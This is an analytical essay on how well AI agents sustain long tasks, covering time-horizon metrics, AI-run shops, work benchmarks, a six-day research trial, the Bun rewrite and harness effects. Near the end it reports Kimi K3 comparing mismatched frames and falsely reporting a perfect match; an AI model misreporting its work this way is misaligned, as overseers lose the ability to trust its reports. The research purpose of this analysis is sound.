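The lowest estimates of what models can do unaided come from the companies that build them. OpenAI publishes figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The technology writer Ramez Naam read the September edition as showing an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. His longer November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible tasks, and at about nine minutes for Google.

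Naam compares these figures with an estimate of what METR would find. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending that relationship to current models gives a horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI. He concludes that METR's chart and the projections based on it are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing.

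Part of the gap comes from differences between the two measures. Naam says that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates of human time are based on its own researchers, this difference in speed could reduce the factor of 33 to about three. The rest would have to come from things METR's tasks leave out, such as vague instructions, faulty tools and the need for judgement. The nine-hour figure is also projected from another index rather than measured in METR's tests.

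The 16-minute figure also gives a one-sided impression of the same data. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each group is placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, a METR-style curve through the two points gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, very close to Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. The 80% horizon makes the agents sound much less capable than their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks does, but both figures describe the same agents.

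The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress appears. In March the corresponding shares were 23% and 13%, which by the same calculation give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times and the 80% horizon by only about a quarter. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But the calculation suggests how Naam can be right that reliable work at OpenAI is growing slowly while the company is also right that its agents have improved a great deal.

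### Handing over a job

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and it completes some tasks that are much longer. The most common misreading is to treat the horizon as a guarantee that the model can finish any task up to that length. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which later explains the method correctly, first describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs a model could do, but The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that enthusiasts have used it to claim that AGI is close, and that chief executives have changed their strategies because of what it seems to imply for their staff.

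Suppose a manager reads that Astra's horizon is about a work week and gives it ten software projects that would each take a freelancer 40 hours. If the projects resemble METR's tasks, she should expect about five to fail, and she won't know which ones. If she needs at least four in five to succeed, she has to choose shorter projects, of just under 13 hours if Ord's constant rate applies, or less than four if Astra's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. Neither figure applies if the projects are messier than METR's tasks, or in law instead of software.

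A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could each work on one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. An agent that runs unattended all weekend on separate small problems therefore hasn't demonstrated a weekend-long time horizon.

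A 50% success rate can still be useful if mistakes are quick to find. If a task takes a person five hours, she could let the model try first, spend an hour checking the result, and do the task herself when the model has failed. This would take her three and a half hours on average. If checking took three hours, the average would be five and a half, which is longer than doing the task without the model. In both cases she is still responsible for noticing the failures, so a long 50% horizon is not enough to make a system "highly autonomous" in the sense of OpenAI's charter.

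## Testing sustained work outside short benchmarks

METR's tasks end when the agent submits its result and a program scores it, whereas in a job the work continues and earlier mistakes can affect it. *AutoVend* (2026), a study of agents that run vending machines, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. To test whether models can handle such lasting effects, companies and researchers have had them run shops, do office tasks, carry out research projects and rewrite a large computer program.

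### Running a business

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run businesses, began with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave agents a vending machine to run for months of simulated time. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Each step is easy, so the test measures whether an agent can stay on course for a long time rather than whether it can do difficult work. The best models of early 2025 made money in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot what they had ordered, and rarely recovered. A later version lasts a full simulated year, and another makes several agents compete.

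In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same thing with a real machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and called it Project Vend. By Anthropic's account of the first month, the Claude model in charge sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". But Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company's staff regularly intervened in the work of its business agents at that time, and that even so no agent made a meaningful profit. The agents handled tools and small tasks well but planned badly and often put pleasing customers before making money.

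For its next experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

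The AI-run store lost money, but the best-known figure for the loss is probably wrong. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report, puts the store "down $62,000" after four months. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of about $39,000. The $62,000 seems to be the store's remaining balance, misreported as its loss.

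The $39,000 figure understates the shop's loss. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 over the five months and a bill of about $20,000 for the use of Claude. If all the revenue went into the account, total spending from it was about $59,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month plus the Claude bill comes to about $57,500. That would leave less than $2,000 for stock and the wages of three employees, which can't be enough, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from other funds.

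Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess the employee. Luna was also too accommodating and approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Other mistakes were simpler. Luna priced a $25 book at $48, and it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked a clerk to pick it up.

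The loss is weak evidence without a comparable shop run by a human manager, because many new boutiques lose money in their first five months. The forgotten policy and the days without staff are better evidence, since a competent manager would seldom make those mistakes. It isn't certain which model made them. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the company's own post, reproduced by NDTV, says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal.

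Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and it later bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), who repeats these stories from the company's blog, adds that the baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". In May, two weeks after the opening, the trade publication PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the takings. The first customers may have come out of curiosity about a café run by an AI, and Mona didn't turn them into regulars.

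### Freelance and office work

A shop is a single case, and it can fail because of a bad location. Benchmarks of paid work include many tasks, but most of these take a person hours rather than months, and the scores depend heavily on what earns credit.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as product animations and architectural drawings. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent as of October 2025 met that standard in 2.5% of projects. OpenAI's GDPval, released the previous month, produced far more encouraging results. Each task requires a single piece of work, such as a legal brief or a care plan, and the tasks cover a wide range of occupations. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.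 At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

Models of the same generation did almost none of the work on the freelance projects and about half on GDPval. The freelance projects are generally longer and often involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, which language models handled poorly. GDPval provides the necessary files and a clear brief, and the model submits its work once. Neither test requires the model to deal with a client who changes the requirements partway through. Both results come from models that are now a year old.

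For three newer benchmarks, OpenAI has reported scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | The work | What earns credit | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 desktop tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a person | Each completed part of a task (partial scoring) | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks across several applications | Only a completely correct final state | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,000 tasks in 55 professional fields | From 0 to 1 per task; a full pass requires 1 | 59.3% |

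*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can complete whole jobs on a computer, moving between several programs. It can be scored with partial credit or with a binary rule that counts only finished tasks. An agent that did nine-tenths of every task but finished none would score 90% with partial credit and zero under the binary rule. Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, so it finished at most 72.6% of the tasks and possibly far fewer. How much a partly finished job is worth to an employer depends on the job. Nine correct chapters of a ten-chapter manual are useful, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit is worse than no transfer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the recurring problems on this benchmark: agents lose track of requirements or of information they found earlier, overlook changes they can't see on the screen, and fail to check their work.

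OSWorld scores also depend on the agent's tools. Most official baselines use only mouse and keyboard actions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets the agent send commands directly to the operating system, which is often quicker and less error-prone than clicking through menus. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those baselines.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which connects business applications. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service, some of which contain irrelevant or misleading records. The agent has to find out how to operate each application and follow the company's rules. A program then checks whether the right data is in the right places, so an agent that updates nine customer records correctly but misses the tenth gets no credit. *AssetForge* (2026) reports a limit of 50 model replies per task. When Shepard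 and Salimans (2026) published *AutomationBench* in April, the best models scored below 10%. Astra scored 41.4% in September, which still left most of the tasks unfinished or wrong.

More than 250 professionals helped to write the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). The agent works with real software, and graders compare its files with reference solutions hidden from the agent. At launch in June, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. That figure can't be compared directly with Astra's score of 59.3% three months later, because it averages many models and harnesses and covers only the hardest tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) explains that the grader also gives partial credit, so 59.3% is only an upper limit on the share of tasks Astra completed in full.

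### Six days of research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on work that no program can grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and their co-authors gave an agent the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model has learned from. Both papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

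Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented GPUs, its own Linux computer and web access. It could hand work to other agents, keep a research log and ask for AI reviews of its drafts.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced fully typeset papers. Only one technical problem, a bug in the harness, needed human help. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

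The research was poor. Most human submissions to NeurIPS are rejected, but these two papers scored only 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the paper that scored 1, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The logs show where the agents went wrong:

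- One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, on the basis of small experiments that couldn't have settled the matter.
- In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding qualifications to their claims and kept the same approach.
- Both spent less than half of the money for the model and stopped with hours to spare, although their papers didn't meet their own standard.
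- Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

These failures differ from those in early Vending-Bench runs. The agents stayed orderly for six days and reported their negative results honestly, but they worked hard on research that wasn't worth continuing, a mistake that is also common among doctoral students.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. They had also answered the questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness can't be the whole explanation. Both models are older than Astra, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do.

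### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, took almost twice as long as the research trial and succeeded. Sumner had written Bun in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to another, Rust. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The agents worked in about 50 automated workflows, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them.

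The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that, at one stage, 64 Claude agents worked in parallel, 16 on each of four copies of the code. They translated the whole program in about two days, and each change went through two reviews to find faults. At first nothing would compile, meaning the computer could not yet turn the new code into a working program. The agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. After that they could run Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks of the program's behaviour and works for both the old and new languages.

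Sumner hadn't expected the port to work. He changed his mind a few days in, when a large share of the tests passed and the new code closely matched the old. He reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than any regular public release. This confirms that the port reached users, though it doesn't rule out undiscovered bugs.

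The result is impressive, and a project of this size would take a human team a long time. But the half a million lines were split among 64 agents, or about 8,400 lines each if divided evenly, so this was not one unbroken task for a single agent. Much of the work could be done file by file, although the compiler errors involved connections between distant parts of the program.

There have been similar successes in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step of a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from those before it. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had produced such a proof of the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. The proof was about 25,000 lines long and took three weeks. Mathematicians supplied an outline and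 expert guidance. GPT-6 Astra has since helped to formalise OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Steps in a long proof depend on earlier ones, and a single error can invalidate the rest. So these proofs are better evidence than the Bun port that a system can sustain a long chain of dependent work. The checker catches a faulty step at once, so errors don't accumulate. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant to prove.

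### Length, vague goals and feedback

The trials differ in much more than length.

| Trial | Goal | Feedback during the work | Automatic check of the result | Human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco shop | Exact (profit), but with no set method | Slow and ambiguous | Only the bank balance | Reminders, permits, legal checks |
| Research papers | An answer good enough to publish | Quick, but hard to act on | None | Bug fix, extra day, request for clearer writing |
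| AutomationBench | Exact | Little | Yes | None |
| Bun port | Exact: same behaviour in a new language | Quick and specific | Yes, for the most part | One engineer on most days |
| Formal proof | Exact | Immediate | Yes | Outline and guidance from experts |

Length alone doesn't explain which projects failed. The Bun port ran for 11 days and the prime number proof for three weeks, while Astra fails most AutomationBench tasks, which allow only 50 replies each. The best evidence that length is a problem in itself comes from Vending-Bench, where the steps were easy and the goal was clear. Those results are from early 2025, and by mid-2026 agents could keep an orderly engineering project going for six days.

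A popular alternative explanation is that models fail when a long task also has a vague goal. This fits the research trial well, since nobody can state in advance exactly what makes a paper worth publishing. It fits the shop less well, because Luna had a clear goal, to make a profit. Luna lacked a quick way to find out which of its decisions were wrong. If a $48 book doesn't sell, the cause may be the price, the book or the lack of customers, and another week of poor sales won't show which.

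AutomationBench also suggests that on a long project, it matters whether the agent can check its own work along the way. The benchmark's goals are exact and a program grades the results, but only the examiners can use that program, and the grade comes after the agent has finished. An agent that updates the wrong customer's record may therefore get no sign of the mistake during the task. Sumner's agents, by contrast, got compiler errors or failed tests, which usually showed where to look.

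Quick feedback isn't always enough, though. The research agents got reviews whenever they asked, and the reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But the fatal problems were listed among dozens of minor ones, with no guidance on what to study instead. Such objections can be harder to act on than a compiler error, which identifies the faulty line, because addressing one like "the examples look hand-picked" may mean starting again.

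The pattern is therefore best described as length combined with feedback that is late, ambiguous or hard to act on, often because the goals are vague. This conclusion is tentative because no trial changed one of these conditions while keeping the others the same. Compared with the research trial, the Bun port also used a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and had far more supervision. Repeating the port without the test suite would give more evidence about the cause than opening another shop.

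### Old results, chosen demonstrations and uncounted help

Results in this field go out of date within months. A critic who quotes "below 10%" for AutomationBench is describing the models of April 2026, and the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index is even older. Supporters of the AGI claim make the same mistake with early successes. Still citing the Stockholm café's first two weeks would be an example. A result can count for or against a current model only if it comes with a date and the name of the model tested.

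Who chose the project also matters. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who discloses both facts at the top of his account. A company can try many projects and publish the one that worked. Kirgis and colleagues raise the same problem with AI-written papers that pass blind peer review. Because such papers are cheap to produce, a developer can submit many and announce only those that a conference accepts. The Bun port shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often. Andon Labs has an interest too, since it opened its platform for AI-run companies to outside users in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

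Human help is the easiest thing to overlook. The AI Luna officially runs Andon Market, but the company dealt with permits and other difficult tasks, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The company also stepped in several times when Luna neglected employment law. One clerk told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss". Another told IEEE Spectrum that he more or less ran the store himself while the AI kept a checklist, according to Slashdot.

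The successful projects also had human help. In a passage that Willison quotes, Sumner explains that for most of the 11 days and afterwards he read the agents' output, looked for problems and had Claude change the workflows to fix them. Kirgis and colleagues documented every intervention, which is better practice because it lets readers judge how much of the work the agent did itself. Eleven days of an engineer's attention is little effort for half a million lines of working code, but a shop owner who has to remind her manager of its own rules saves much less. In both cases, a person had to notice when something had gone wrong.

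## Why long work fails: missing ability or missing equipment

Agents do worst on long jobs when feedback is late or hard to act on, but that pattern doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the system. Some proposed causes are faults in the neural network, and others are faults in the harness, the software built around it. The difference matters for the claim that current models are already AGI. If they have every necessary ability, engineers only have to build a better harness, but if an ability is missing, a harness can at best hide the gap.

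### Accumulating errors

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.37. Like Ord's half-life model, this calculation treats every mistake as fatal. Real agents repair some of theirs. If $e$ is the chance of a mistake at each step, $r$ the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, and $n$ the number of steps, the chance of success is

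$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-r)\,e\bigr)^n$$

An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and never repairs them has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, its chance rises to 90%, and it falls to 37% only when the task reaches 1,000 steps.

Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore have large effects on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. If models don't correct their mistakes, one that is right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. The two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps.

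Agents repair many more of their mistakes when something alerts them. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 failure signals, such as error messages and failed tests, in runs of Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Agents most often responded by diagnosing or patching the fault, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. Models do much worse without such signals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of three models in which the strongest corrected only 17% of its own errors unaided, while the weakest corrected 27%. One explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to correct. However, the models compared are old and include GPT-3.5.

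Unnoticed mistakes do the most damage. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can leave a filter out of a database query, get a plausible table, and use it in every later step. The final report is then internally consistent but wrong. Mistakes can also affect things outside the model, for example by overwriting a file. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves the agent's context and working environment together, so that the agent can return to an earlier state and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This makes mistakes easier to undo, but they still have to be detected first.

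### Models misled by their own mistakes

The formula above assumes a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the rate rises during a simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they had to do only one of these, but they had difficulty keeping the total up to date while doing both.

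The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more wrong answers. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after 99 correct answers, so length alone did not explain their decline. They made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and when a text is full of errors, the most likely continuation contains another error.

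Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning before each answer removed it. Qwen3 models trained to reason this way were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers, and the harness had deleted their earlier reasoning. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

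Later work suggests that reasoning doesn't solve the problem everywhere. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles with a failed attempt in the context. The models' new solutions resembled the failed attempt and often repeated similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. The effect was smaller in the best models but still present. The two results are compatible, because a model can easily ignore a wrong total when it can add everything up again, but a page of plausible, faulty reasoning gives it an approach to follow.

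A harness can reduce the effect by removing old material from the context. In Sinha and colleagues' task, models without reasoning did better when they saw only the most recent turns. But removing material can also hurt performance. Astra lost so many points on ARC-AGI-3 because its earlier reasoning was discarded. A good harness would have to keep the sound reasoning and drop the rest, and telling them apart takes judgement.

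### What a summary leaves out

When a long job no longer fits in the context window, most harnesses use compaction, which means summarising the history and continuing from the summary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can do this in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point. The agent finished 57% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

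Summaries that left something out often caused the agent to repeat work until it ran out of actions. Those that presented a tentative finding as established tended to make it stop too early with the wrong answer.

The test is harsher than ordinary use. Coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, and a current agent would have no reason to summarise histories that short. An agent also failed if it needed one more action than the original run. Some of the loss would probably have occurred even with the full history.

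Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied more realistic jobs, such as reproducing a research paper or rewriting a program from scratch. They varied how full the context could get before the harness summarised it. For OpenAI's models, the lowest setting led to 15 to 28 summaries per run, compared with two or fewer at the highest. The setting made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did much worse on the research papers when summaries were frequent. The samples were small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting.

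Both studies found that it matters where the agent stores its progress, so they agree more than their headline results suggest. In Chen and colleagues' web searches, the evidence existed only in the context, and success fell from 53% when the summary came early to 35% when it came late. In coding, success rose from 64% with an early summary to 86% with a late one, because by then the agent had saved much of its work in files it could reread.

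Instructions are usually not in those files. The program-writing tasks had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them, and about two were gone after ten summaries. In real sessions between users and coding agents, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared from summaries about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Luna's forgotten attendance policy looks like the same kind of loss, though it may have had another cause. A harness can repeat the original rules after every summary, so that part of the problem is missing equipment. It is harder to decide which of a user's hundred later remarks were meant to be permanent.

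### Learning that does not last

A language model's adjustable numbers, called weights, normally stay fixed after release. An agent can learn a client's preferences during a conversation, but that learning exists only in the context and is lost with it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the ten-domain profile. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. People do this routinely. For example, a new employee who is slow in January is usually faster by June, even without written notes.

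Developers substitute notes and retrieval, a search through stored text for relevant material. *EdgeBench* (2026) used such notes in 12-hour runs with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In one arrangement, a series of fresh copies of the agent worked on the same files, each reading and updating a progress file left by the previous copy. *EdgeBench* reports that this often worked better than one continuous session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment in which adding long-term memory to a harness raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, more than any other component.

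Notes have limits. In one experiment, Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it, so nothing was lost. The scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell. An agent can only look something up if it realises there is something to look up. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. An editor who has worked with the same novelist for ten years couldn't put everything she has learned about his drafts into a file.

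The more direct solution is to keep updating the model's weights after release. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. A company would also have a different model for each customer and would have to repeat safety testing on each one. Some researchers compromise by training models to manage their own memory. Salle and colleagues mention MemAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to maintain a fixed-length memory while reading, and the coding company Cursor, which includes summarising in the training of its Composer model. These models get better at taking notes, but they still don't learn from the jobs they do after release.

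### Practice on short, checkable tasks

Developers train models to reason and act largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. This works best when attempts are short and a program can check the results. An agent could make 240 ten-minute attempts in the time it takes to make one 40-hour attempt, and get 240 rewards instead of one. The single reward also doesn't show which of the thousands of steps led to success. *ReflectPO* (2026) notes that longer sequences of actions make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. Models should therefore be best at work that is easiest to reward, which fits their success with code and formal proofs and their trouble with open-ended research.

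However, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps of the adding task in one turn when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with reinforcement learning, could complete more than 100. Training on checkable problems evidently helped the model carry out longer tasks rather than limiting it to short ones. But adding numbers is also a checkable problem, so the gain may not extend to running a shop. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same computing power, one on short tasks and the other on long ones, and compare them on long jobs that neither had practised.

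### The two positions

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current models already have the ability. Its author, a programmer who had been using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, considered them able to think, plan and pursue goals. He was less sure that they could attempt most human tasks, but attributed this more to "a limitation of their harnesses" than to the models. One commenter suggests that notepads and groups of agents might amount to a weak form of continual learning if today's models had better harnesses. Another calls AGI "latent", meaning that no existing system deserves the name but someone could build one from existing technology.

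Ajeya Cotra disagrees. At the start of 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the lack of a perfect harness does not fully explain the shortfall. She thinks agents can beat experts at one-off tasks and still fail more often at long, open-ended projects because they are worse than people at learning on the job and have less flexible long-term memory. In an April 2026 interview, reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis named similar weaknesses in continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. He included consistency because models that solve difficult mathematical problems still make elementary mistakes.

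Even if long work fails because models lack equipment rather than ability, it doesn't follow that AGI is here. A model that would be AGI in a harness nobody has built is like an engine without a car, and "latent AGI" is a more accurate term for it.

The two positions lead to different predictions about how a fixed model will perform as its harness improves. If equipment is the problem, the model's success on long tasks should keep rising. If an ability is missing, success should rise at first, as engineers remove obvious faults, and then level off below what people achieve.

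### The same model in different harnesses

Li and colleagues tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses, and also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. These are each model's lowest and highest scores on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% (PI) | 57% (OpenHands) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% (OpenHands) | 60% (PI) |
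| GLM-5.3 | 32% (PI) | 43% (DeepSeek Harness) |
| Kimi K3 | 11% (OpenHands and PI) | 29% (openJiuwen) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% (OpenHands) | 10% (DeepSeek Harness) |

Changing the harness nearly doubled Claude's score and reversed its ranking against Astra. PI, a minimal harness with four tools, was best for Astra and worst for Claude, so the best harness depends on the model. The model also mattered, since DeepSeek V4 Pro never scored above 10% and Astra never scored below 49%. Each model attempted each task once, so the smaller differences could be luck.

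A harness designed to improve performance can also bring a large gain. *LongHorizon-Harness* adds a layer that tracks the state of the task. With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus and the same underlying agent software, this raised the pass rate on long computer tasks from 51.8% to 80.7%. The harness's developers ran the test themselves, but if the result holds up elsewhere, it would support the view that long work fails because of missing equipment.

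Other experiments suggest that the gains level off. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the companies' specialised harnesses did not lengthen the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 compared with METR's own simple harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores for software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while its successors Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Even the lowest score from the newer models was almost 20 points above the older model's best.

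Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller effect in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Most of the scores were above 95%, which left little room for differences, so the result can't show that harnesses are unimportant in general.

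The experiments support a mixed answer for work that lasts hours. A badly matched harness can halve a model's score, but among harnesses that suit the model the differences are usually modest, and a better model often gains more than a better harness. The experiments hardly test the abilities that Cotra and Hassabis consider missing, because learning on the job takes weeks, while Terminal-Bench 4 allows eight hours per task and the *EdgeBench* runs lasted twelve. A better experiment would keep one model in the same job for three months, give it the best available notes and retrieval, and compare its improvement between the first week and the twelfth with that of a new employee. If each improvement to the notes made the agent learn faster, that would support the view that models lack equipment. If the agent still made first-week mistakes in the twelfth week, whatever the notes, Cotra would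 probably be right that models lack an ability.

### Blaming only the harness, or only the model

The claim that the harness causes every failure can never be disproved, since there is always another harness to try, but in one of Li and colleagues' cases the fault lay in the model's choice of test. Kimi K3 had to design a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. In the openJiuwen harness, it fixed most of the faults, then made the remaining mismatch disappear by comparing frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the design. When the harness prompted it to check all the requirements again, it spent seven more turns repeating the same comparison and again reported a perfect match, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. In another harness, Kimi K3 removed the defect and passed, so it doesn't always make this mistake.

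The opposite error is to attribute every failure to the model. On a different task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image, and it wrote a command that left the image editor waiting for input. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. In openJiuwen, the same fault produced a timeout message after five minutes. The model read the message, saw that its command lacked an instruction to quit, and finished the task. The first result doesn't show that Kimi K3 can't recover from mistakes, because the model had no chance to correct the command before the deadline.

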